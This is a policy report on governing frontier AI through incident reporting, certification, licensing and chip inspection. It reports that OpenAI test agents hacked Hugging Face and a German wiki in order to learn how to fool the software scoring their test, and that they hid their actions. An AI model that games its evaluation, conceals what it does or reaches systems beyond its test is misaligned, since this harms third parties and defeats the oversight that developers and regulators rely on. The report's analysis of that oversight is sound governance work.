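| 27 June | Another OpenAI team, following up an automatic warning, finds related activity |
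| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affects OpenAI's data |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible and says so publicly a day later |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account with evidence from its systems |
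| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report; METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, publish a 91-page analysis |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief |

Hugging Face also told the police and hired forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The public therefore heard about the attack from the victim, five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility.

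### Which events count

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within 15 days. New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the event shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. A state official said at a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

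The definition is circular, because a developer may have to investigate an event thoroughly before it can tell whether the law requires a report. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not establish whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, METR and Redwood found that the agents had done so, and that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the software scoring their test. Earlier accounts had said that the agents were trying to get the test answers. No AI law had required the investigation that produced this evidence of deception.

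The EU's rules are broader but leave a different gap. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act does not define lesser incidents or require reports of them, according to draft guidelines in the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duties begin only when a model goes on the market, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never put on the market.

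OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the German case, in which its agents had taken over a website in May. Mission Local reports that the public learned of it months later through Reuters.

The OECD has the nearest thing to an international definition of an AI incident. Its online monitor distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, in which it could have. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) classes the breach as an incident because it disrupted a company and harmed its property. The Commission tries to align its monitoring with the OECD's framework, according to the law firm Freshfields. However, the monitor's entry on the breach relies on a news article, and a register built from news coverage will miss incidents that companies keep out of the news.

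Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that could change a government's view of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability or security failures. This is a better basis for reporting than harm, but "unexpected" leaves the developer a lot of discretion. The law could add a few triggers that any engineer can recognise, such as an agent reaching a system outside its test without permission. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had an incident to report in late May, about six weeks before the attack peaked.

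A low reporting threshold would produce many reports. METR had already documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour by agents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies file a short notice during an emergency, a full account later, and periodic summaries of less urgent events. OpenAI now wants a stronger law in California, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

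### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate and decided what they could examine. According to Jackson and Ford, three researchers had six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts. They could not read everything, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents, and they received much of the data late.

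The reviewers' mandate covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, so it missed the first warning signs in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. METR was open about these limits, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that the review was never a full search for root causes. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing the agents' raw reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. But a company with more to hide could have chosen not to invite reviewers.

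California's attorney general has since announced an investigation. Prosecutors can demand documents that METR could not, but they look for lawbreaking and may keep what they learn confidential for years. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own findings. People would then learn from incidents sooner, as long as the researchers did not need the company's permission.

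### The UN Panel's brief

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, according to its summary page. The Panel had no private evidence, so the restrictions OpenAI had placed on METR limited the Panel too.

The members defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The members concluded that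 greater capability can help misaligned agents find loopholes and hide their actions. They wrote that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

They declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and they made no recommendations, but they reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt. They observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is the best argument for reporting across borders.

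In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Panel treated a company's failure as a fault in its model. They say anyone who gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces any rules should expect harmful shortcuts. They also criticise language that credits the agents with motives, and argue that liability for corporate misconduct gives governments enough reason to act without a disputed forecast of catastrophe.

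The Panel's members anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that words like "cheat" were shorthand, and that the behaviour followed from corporate choices about training, testing and access. The complaint about emphasis is still fair. The Panel probably focused on the agents partly because it had a detailed outside study of them and no comparable study of the company. Liability would not remove the need for reporting, because victims can sue only if they know they were harmed and who was responsible.

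### How three older systems work

Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio asked the UN Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face made related requests, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Governments already run similar reporting systems for nuclear and air accidents and for disease.

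| | Nuclear accidents | Air accidents | Disease outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, under the International Civil Aviation Organization | International Health Regulations, 2005 |
| Trigger | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety in another state | A death, serious injury, major damage or missing aircraft, or a serious near miss | An event that may be an international emergency; four questions guide the decision |
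| Deadline | At once | Notification with minimum delay; preliminary report within 30 days; final report within a year if possible | 48 hours to assess the event, then 24 hours to notify |
| Body | The IAEA, which passes the information to other states | An investigation authority independent of the aviation regulator, normally in the state where the accident happened | The World Health Organization (WHO), whose Director-General may declare an emergency on the advice of a committee |

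Governments adopted the nuclear convention in response to Chernobyl, five months after the accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The convention's duties fall on states, so an AI equivalent would achieve little unless national laws first required developers to inform their own governments. It would also depend more on honest reporting, because neighbouring countries can measure radiation but may not notice an AI agent in their computers.

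Nuclear regulators rate accidents on a scale from 1 to 7. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then raised the rating to 5, and to 7 a month after the accident began. A scale for AI incidents should allow similar revisions, so that developers don't wait to report an incident until they understand how serious it is.

Aviation has the best model for investigations. Investigators look for causes and do not assign blame, and experts from the manufacturer can help without controlling the inquiry. Under such rules, OpenAI's engineers would have explained their systems to an independent authority with a legal right to the records. A preliminary report would have been due by 12 August, two weeks before METR and Redwood published theirs. Aviation rules also require a state that receives a safety recommendation from another state to say within 90 days what it will do, or why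 it will do nothing. But the rules for deciding who leads an inquiry would need to change for AI, because an aircraft crashes in one place, while an agent running in California may damage a system in Germany, and both governments would have a claim to investigate.

The health rules are strongest when a government would rather not share information. The WHO may follow up news reports and other unofficial sources and ask the state concerned to confirm them within 24 hours. An AI body with that power could have asked the US government about the German website as soon as rumours appeared.

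But officials can have good information and still act late, as the WHO did during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Guinea confirmed the outbreak in March 2014, and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June that it was out of control. The WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. Internal emails later obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO officials had discussed declaring an emergency in June, but worried that it might anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people, and a review panel commissioned by the WHO called the delay unjustifiable. An official who had to declare an AI emergency would face similar pressure from the developer's home government.

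### Reports that cannot be used against the reporter

People who see a near miss may keep quiet if they could lose their job for reporting it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach, but United had warned only its own pilots.

American aviation has had a confidential reporting scheme since 1976. The regulator pays for it, but NASA runs it because NASA cannot punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent in more than two million reports.

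A similar scheme for AI could receive reports from engineers at every developer and warn the others. Anthropic and Meta, which later disclosed their own incidents, could have checked their tests weeks earlier if the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' activity in May had reported it through such a scheme. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation because there are few frontier developers and their engineers know one another's work, so the body in charge might have to wait until several companies had reported similar problems before publishing details.

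Governments also have to share the information they receive. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement. Some American state laws restrict what agencies may share about models that companies use internally. The federal government might then know less about an incident than the state agency that received the report.

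### Calling a meeting before anything goes wrong

The September Call for Control proposes holding meetings when a model crosses a capability threshold. These meetings could take place before any incident, so somebody would first have to measure the model's capabilities.

AISI's tests of OpenAI's two "Critical" models showed that hacking ability can already be tested, but no rule required governments to meet over the results. For such a rule, states would have to agree on a score and on test conditions, including the time limit.

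Loss of control is much harder to measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for finding out whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on existing tests only because its training taught it to. Regulators have not solved this either. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. A threshold for loss of control would therefore rest largely on expert judgement, which a government that disliked the conclusion could easily dispute, so states would do better to start with hacking.

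Who may call the meeting matters just as much. If any state could, rivals might call meetings to embarrass one another. Russia called a formal meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022 over its allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the states that attended did not agree on a conclusion. A developer's home government, by contrast, would be tempted to wait. The UN Secretary-General can already bring a threat to peace before the Security Council, but he has no staff of his own to test AI systems.

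An automatic rule would avoid some of this. Governments could agree to meet whenever two public institutes in different countries found that a model had passed the threshold. Nobody would have to take the political risk of declaring an emergency. But a developer could prevent the meeting by refusing to let a second institute test the model, so governments could also agree to meet after any such refusal.

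Without a new treaty, the participants in a meeting could not order a developer to do anything. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. A meeting with a narrow agenda could still be useful. Governments could warn hospitals and power companies, arrange early access for the people who repair vulnerable software, and ask the home government to delay a release until the repairs were ready.

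False alarms would do harm. In 2009 the WHO declared an influenza pandemic that turned out milder than many experts had feared. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, complained of wasted money and unjustified fear. For AI, if ministers had to meet in person every time a new model did well on a hacking test, they would soon send their deputies instead. Criminals and foreign intelligence services could also learn from a public announcement which model is worth stealing.

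Silence can do more harm, but the harm is harder to foresee, and officials rarely get blamed for a meeting they did not call. The solution is to make the first response easy to arrange. Technical staff from the testing institutes could hold a confidential call within two days of any credible report, and ministers would meet only if a second laboratory confirmed the danger. The first signs of trouble at OpenAI in May would have justified such a call, though not a summit.

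## International standards, certification and licensing

Standards, certification and licensing set conditions before a developer builds a dangerous model, whereas an emergency call between governments takes place afterwards. Proposals for an international AI agency often mix up three designs that would give the agency very different powers.

- In standard-setting, an international body writes rules, and each state decides whether to make them law.
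- In certification of states, the body also audits national regulators, and certified states may limit trade with the rest.
- In direct licensing, the body itself decides whether a company may train or release a model.

### Standards that states apply themselves

A common standard saves national regulators from working out the same safety rules separately. Ho and colleagues add that it puts some pressure on reluctant governments and makes later agreements easier to negotiate. It also does not require a treaty. The International Organization for Standardization has written thousands of industry standards without one.

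A government can adopt an international standard and never enforce it, and no other body is responsible for checking. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) proposed an organisation that would begin as a forum for debate and gradually become a regulator, eventually with the power to make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. They expected states to cooperate sincerely because no state could escape the changes that AI would bring. That was optimistic, since a government can take AI seriously and still prefer to write its own rules.

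### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for certification, a five-step process run by an International AI Organization (IAIO). The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, and it would deal with states and leave companies to national regulators.

1. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and the regulators themselves.
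2. Each state passes a law requiring three kinds of licence. A developer needs one for each model above a certain amount of compute, and another to operate as a company that trains such models. Large data centres need the third, and may not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.
3. The IAIO audits the state. Its auditors check whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator is able to enforce it.
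4. The IAIO certifies the state or refuses to.
5. Certified states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting advanced chips and models to those states.

Trager and colleagues suggest example thresholds of 10^24 FLOP for a model (a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk) and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. They expect regulators to adjust the compute figure as training methods improve.

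Governments are usually reluctant to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave that to others. The IAIO could counter this by making enforcement of the trade limits a condition of certification, so a government that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that this stricter version would be harder to launch and might collapse if one large market left.

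The plan also protects commercial secrets better than an international inspectorate would. American officials would examine OpenAI's models, and the IAIO would review those officials' work. A small country without such officials could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to punish them. But the IAIO would still need to know a good deal about the latest methods. If a developer found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, the threshold would be ten times too high. The developer's government could recommend a lower threshold without explaining why, but other governments might not trust the advice.

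An audit could also find a regulator's staff, budget and test records in order even though its tests had failed to detect a model's dangerous ability. To guard against this, the IAIO could give every regulator the same practice model with a known hidden ability and see which regulators find it. That would test their skill without exposing any company's secrets.

The import ban has held up less well. Programmers now use AI to write so much software that few digital products contain no AI-written code, and a customs officer can't tell which model helped to design a car. A ban on selling access to uncertified models would be narrower and much easier to enforce.

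### How aviation audits regulators

Trager and colleagues took much of their plan from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Since 1999 ICAO has audited its member states on whether they can supervise their airlines, airports and air traffic control. The auditors use a standard list of questions on subjects from aviation law to pilot licensing. The state must then submit a plan to correct the problems they found. If a failure puts flights at immediate risk, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern", which other governments may use as a reason to restrict the country's airlines.

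In early 2015, for example, ICAO's auditors found serious faults in how Thailand's regulator certified airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO published its concern that June. Thailand created a new regulator, which re-examined the airlines, and ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which assesses foreign regulators separately, downgraded Thailand in December 2015 and did not restore its rating until April 2025. The audit and the loss of business came so close together that it is hard to say which persuaded the Thai government to reform. Airlines with good safety records also lost business because of their regulator's failings.

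A poorer state may be willing to change but lack the people to do it. Trager and colleagues recount that after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO organised help from specialists in Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States, while France, Britain and Singapore provided training courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved ICAO's safety concern, but the EU continued to ban Kyrgyz airlines from its airspace for years afterwards. Large markets make their own decisions about access, so satisfying the international auditor may not be enough to regain it.

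### How the money-laundering lists work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It is small, with 65 people according to Lawfare. Its assessors judge a country's laws and, using 11 outcomes, whether those laws work in practice. FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list", which means the country has promised to correct them by agreed deadlines under closer monitoring (FATF, 2026). It can put countries that fail to cooperate on a "black list". In June 2026 FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs.

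FATF's grey list gets its force from banks, which treat listed countries as riskier customers, although the list itself does not prohibit any transaction. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *The Bankers' Blacklist* that banks in a listed country then press their own government for new laws, and that compliance improves substantially. In a talk at UCLA, she said listed countries face payment delays and higher charges. South Africa's parliament rushed through two laws in late 2022 to avoid the list. FATF listed the country anyway in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025, after the government completed all 22 items in its action plan.

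Economists disagree about how much a listing costs a country. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a large fall in capital inflows to listed countries. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the effect of the listing from the effect of bad news that comes out during an assessment. They estimate that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. After a country leaves the list, it recovers only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

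Other researchers have found little or no effect. In a 2009 study of 38 tax havens, which Lagarda and Verastegui review, Kudrle found little systematic change after a listing. Banks can also use many competing lists and companies that check individual clients. Governments may therefore pass laws mainly because they fear being listed, whether or not a listing would do them much harm. That fear would be enough for an AI agency at first, but it would weaken if a few listed states suffered no visible loss.

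Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. The United States has never been on the grey list, although FATF gave it the lowest rating in 2016 for its rules on identifying the owners of companies. The evidence on new laws and lost capital does not show that the lists reduce money laundering, which Lagarda and Verastegui did not try to measure. An AI certificate could likewise lead to many new laws without making any model safer.

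A certification scheme for AI could avoid some of this unfairness. Most countries have no frontier developer and no data centre large enough to train a frontier model. The IAIO could certify these countries after a short check, so that a hospital in Namibia would not lose access to good models because its government lacked an AI regulator. Only the few states where companies train these models would need full audits, although those states are also the best able to ignore a bad result.

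### Licensing by an international agency

The ethicist Peter Kirchschläger wants the UN to create an International Data-Based Systems Agency. Under his proposal, described in Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight*, the agency would help decide which AI products may go on the market. Developers would therefore have to satisfy the agency as well as their own governments.

Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* describes an organisation that would license the programming interfaces through which customers' software sends requests to a model. It would deal only with catastrophic risks, leaving out subjects such as privacy and bias on which states are unlikely to agree. If a developer broke the rules, the organisation could remove its interface from a central register or revoke the access keys. Licensed interfaces could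 share an internet domain, ".aiapi", so that customers could recognise them.

Bayer argues that this would work without governments having to force anyone, because most people use powerful models through such interfaces. But the developers issue the keys, so the organisation could revoke them only if the developers let it. A company that lost its ".aiapi" address could also move to another address the same day. Bayer acknowledges that unregistered interfaces and models in private use would escape the system.

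International licensing of companies already exists for deep seabed mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to explore for minerals in international waters needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a member state. If the Authority refuses, the company can take the case to a special chamber of an international tribunal. But the United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the US government for permission to mine there instead. An AI developer could similarly bypass an international licensing agency if its home country didn't join.

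### One model under each design

Suppose a company in Chile trains a model that is exceptionally good at hacking and wants to sell it in Europe and Asia. An international body has written a safety test for hacking ability, and the model fails it.

| | Standard-setting | Certification of states | Direct licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the test? | The international body, but Chile need not use it | The IAIO sets the minimum; Chile can add to it | The agency |
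| Who sees the model? | Chile's regulator, if Chilean law requires a test | Chile's regulator, or the IAIO if Chile asks for help | The agency's own testers |
| Who can say no? | Chile, or any country that wants to keep the model out | Chile can refuse the model; certified states can shut out Chilean AI if Chile loses its certificate | The agency, for every member state |
| Who hears an appeal? | Chilean courts | Chilean courts hear the company; Chile needs an appeal body within the IAIO | A tribunal that member states create |

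If Chile wanted to protect its only AI company, it could release the model under standard-setting without breaking any international rule. Certification would discourage this, because every Chilean developer could lose its foreign customers over one careless approval. However, that penalty might come long after the release, since an auditor would first have to discover the mistake. Only direct licensing would let somebody outside Chile stop the model before its release. It would also require the company to hand a dangerous model to an international organisation, and Chile to accept a decision it might think wrong.

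### Licensing in practice in the United States

The closest thing to such a veto in 2026 belonged to one government, the United States. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on access to new models before release, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence.

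On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using that model and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. The dispute concerned a way to bypass the model's protections. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

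In legal terms, the department did impose a licence requirement, using a procedure for confidentially telling a company that it now needs permission to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives two reasons to doubt that this was lawful. First, one of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the department's letter covered foreigners everywhere. Second, a person who sends a question to a model receives only an answer, which is hardly an export of the model itself. The department could reply that rivals can train a copy on enough of those answers. A customer sued on 23 June, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual court review.

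On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI did not think this should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the Trump administration had approved a general release. In mid-July, the administration also began to decide which companies could have early access to new models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

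Officials completed the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*. He points out that the public does not know which models the framework covers, or whether developers may still share them with other governments. He argues at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single government step amounts to licensing, but that together they do because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

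Conner is right about the effect, though one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch are weak evidence of a settled system. He is a critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation, whose politics are very different, reaches a similar view. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes an involuntary system of advance approval. But a licensing law normally sets out what applicants must show, how long a decision will take and where they can appeal. American developers have none of these assurances, and the executive order states that it creates no right enforceable in court. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block an openly mandatory permit unless Congress passed a law authorizing it. The government avoids that problem as long as companies agree to its requests.

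The June letter also cut off people outside the United States, who had no say in any of this. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the episode shows that access to AI has become a matter of national security. The episode is also a practical argument for international rules, because under them a British bank that depends on an American model would at least know in advance on what grounds it could lose access.

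### Objections to licensing

A licensing agency needs a standard to measure models against. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the June decision for following no formal test and no agreed threshold. An agency could write both for hacking now, using tests like those at AISI. It could also require protection against theft, access for outside testers and prompt incident reports, none of which depend on measuring danger. Nobody can yet test reliably for loss of control, so an agency could not honestly certify a model as safe from it, but it could license the developer's precautions and say openly that the risk remained.

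Companies could also end up writing the standard. In the autumn the White House and some leading developers released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a route to self-regulation and mostly welcomes it. A licensing agency in a hurry might adopt that text, and newcomers would then have to meet rules that their largest competitors helped draft.

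In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), Kristian Stout approves of the order's voluntary approach but warns that secret benchmarks could turn it into a barrier that favours established companies. A high compute threshold would spare small developers, because anyone who trains a model above it has already spent millions of dollars, but it would not help customers who have to wait for access. If the government picks trusted partners for early access, large companies with lobbyists may get new models weeks before their rivals. Published criteria could give earlier access to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which the order mentions as possible users of covered models for cyber defence.

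Delay matters more in AI than in most licensed industries. According to the blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an earlier draft of the order provided for 90 days of review, a long time for companies that release new models every few months. Thirty days is more realistic, since OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the reported approval. An international agency would be slower if member states had to vote on each model. They could instead let its technical staff decide on each model by a set deadline, after which the developer could go ahead unless the agency had published a specific reason to wait.

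Open models are harder to regulate. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them. Any agency that licensed the developer loses control of them too. The country where the company trains the model therefore has to decide before publication whether to allow it. If that country refuses to take part, trade limits will not stop people elsewhere from downloading the weights. Cody argues that the controls on Anthropic could not last while customers could get similar abilities elsewhere. Other states could still withhold advanced chips, which would slow work on the next model but would not recall weights already published. This is a reason to combine licensing with checks on data centres, and to fund defences against models that are released anyway.

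Whoever holds a veto may use it for other purposes. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a later administration will use a well-meant choke point as a political tool. Conner imagines a president giving one party early access to the best models before an election, or blocking a competitor of a company he has invested in. When the administration restricted Anthropic's models, it was already in a legal fight with the company, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real reason.

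Conflicts between member states can also undermine trust in international bodies. India's foreign minister told members of his party in 2021 that Pakistan had stayed on FATF's grey list because of his government's efforts. Pakistan did have gaps in its laws, but the remark made it easier for Pakistani politicians to dismiss the list as Indian policy. Trager and colleagues expect even sharper conflicts over AI, because the permanent members of the Security Council disagree about it more than they do about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons.

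Conner proposes a US law that would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule the decision. States could veto the basic standards of the organisation Bayer proposes, but could not interfere when its staff applied them to a particular company. The two ideas fit together well. An international agency could suspend a model for 30 days on technical grounds and publish its reasons, while a longer suspension would need the approval of judges whom no single government had chosen.

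## Inspection by an international agency

A licence or a suspension works only if somebody can check whether the developer obeys it. Most proposals for international inspection focus on the advanced chips for training frontier models and the data centres that house them. Inspectors can count chips more easily than models, which are files that anyone with access can copy. The usual precedent is the IAEA. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the agency's purposes as promoting peaceful nuclear energy, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and verifying that states comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

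### How the IAEA verifies

Under the NPT of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA. Verification has five steps.

1. Declaration. The state reports its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and updates the figures as material moves.
2. Material accounting. Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they measure at the end.
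3. Routine inspection. Inspectors visit declared facilities to take measurements and check seals and cameras. They usually give at least 24 hours' or a week's notice, depending on the material, but can make some visits without warning.
4. Short-notice access. Some states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that dates from 1997. In these states inspectors can visit places that hold no declared material with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces to look for traces of uranium.
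5. Referral. The IAEA's Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit, can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

Accounting alone can miss the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, 80 kg could go missing without showing clearly in the accounts, so inspectors also need the seals and cameras.

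Accounting also does not cover material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. Governments wrote the Additional Protocol in response. More than 140 states now apply it, but adopting it is voluntary.

### Chips and data centres in place of uranium

An AI agency could copy all five steps, though some would be easier than in the nuclear case and others harder.

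| IAEA step | Equivalent for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States list advanced chips, large data centres and planned training runs | Few companies make the chips, so inspectors can compare the lists with sales records |
| Material accounting | Inspectors count chips against a register and compare hours of use with the operator's logs | Chips are easy to count, but the count does not show what they computed |
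| Routine inspection | Inspectors check randomly chosen racks for missing chips or altered monitoring equipment | Companies fear for their trade secrets |
| Short-notice access | Inspectors visit a building whose power use or heat suggests an undeclared data centre | Uranium particles can last for years, while an operator can delete a model and its logs |
| Referral | The agency reports the state to the Security Council, or to the countries that export chips | Exporters can withhold chips without a vote at the UN |

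*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, explains that compute suits this kind of checking because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have enough of it to matter. The brief adds that compute is contested because some countries already restrict exports of key hardware.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of examining every one. Suppose an operator has secretly moved 10,000 chips out of a data centre that should hold 100,000. If inspectors check 30 positions at random, their chance of finding at least one empty is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 1,000 chips are missing, they need to check about 300 positions to be equally confident. They would also have to test that each chip they check works, since the operator could fill the gaps with dummies.

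### How quickly a training run passes a threshold

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the share of that speed it reaches in practice (its utilisation), times the length of the run. Take a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

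10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Several governments have used 10^26 FLOP of training compute as a threshold for extra scrutiny. A site with a million advanced AI chips would pass it in under three days. An inspector who came once a year would probably arrive after the training run had ended, and no practical schedule of visits would be frequent enough. An agency would need equipment that stays in the data centre and reports continuously.

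An operator could also split the run over ten sites with 10,000 chips each. In 29 days each site would contribute 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 10^26. A register that listed only larger sites would miss all ten. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The single large site would be exactly at that threshold, but each of the ten smaller sites would have only a tenth of that capacity.

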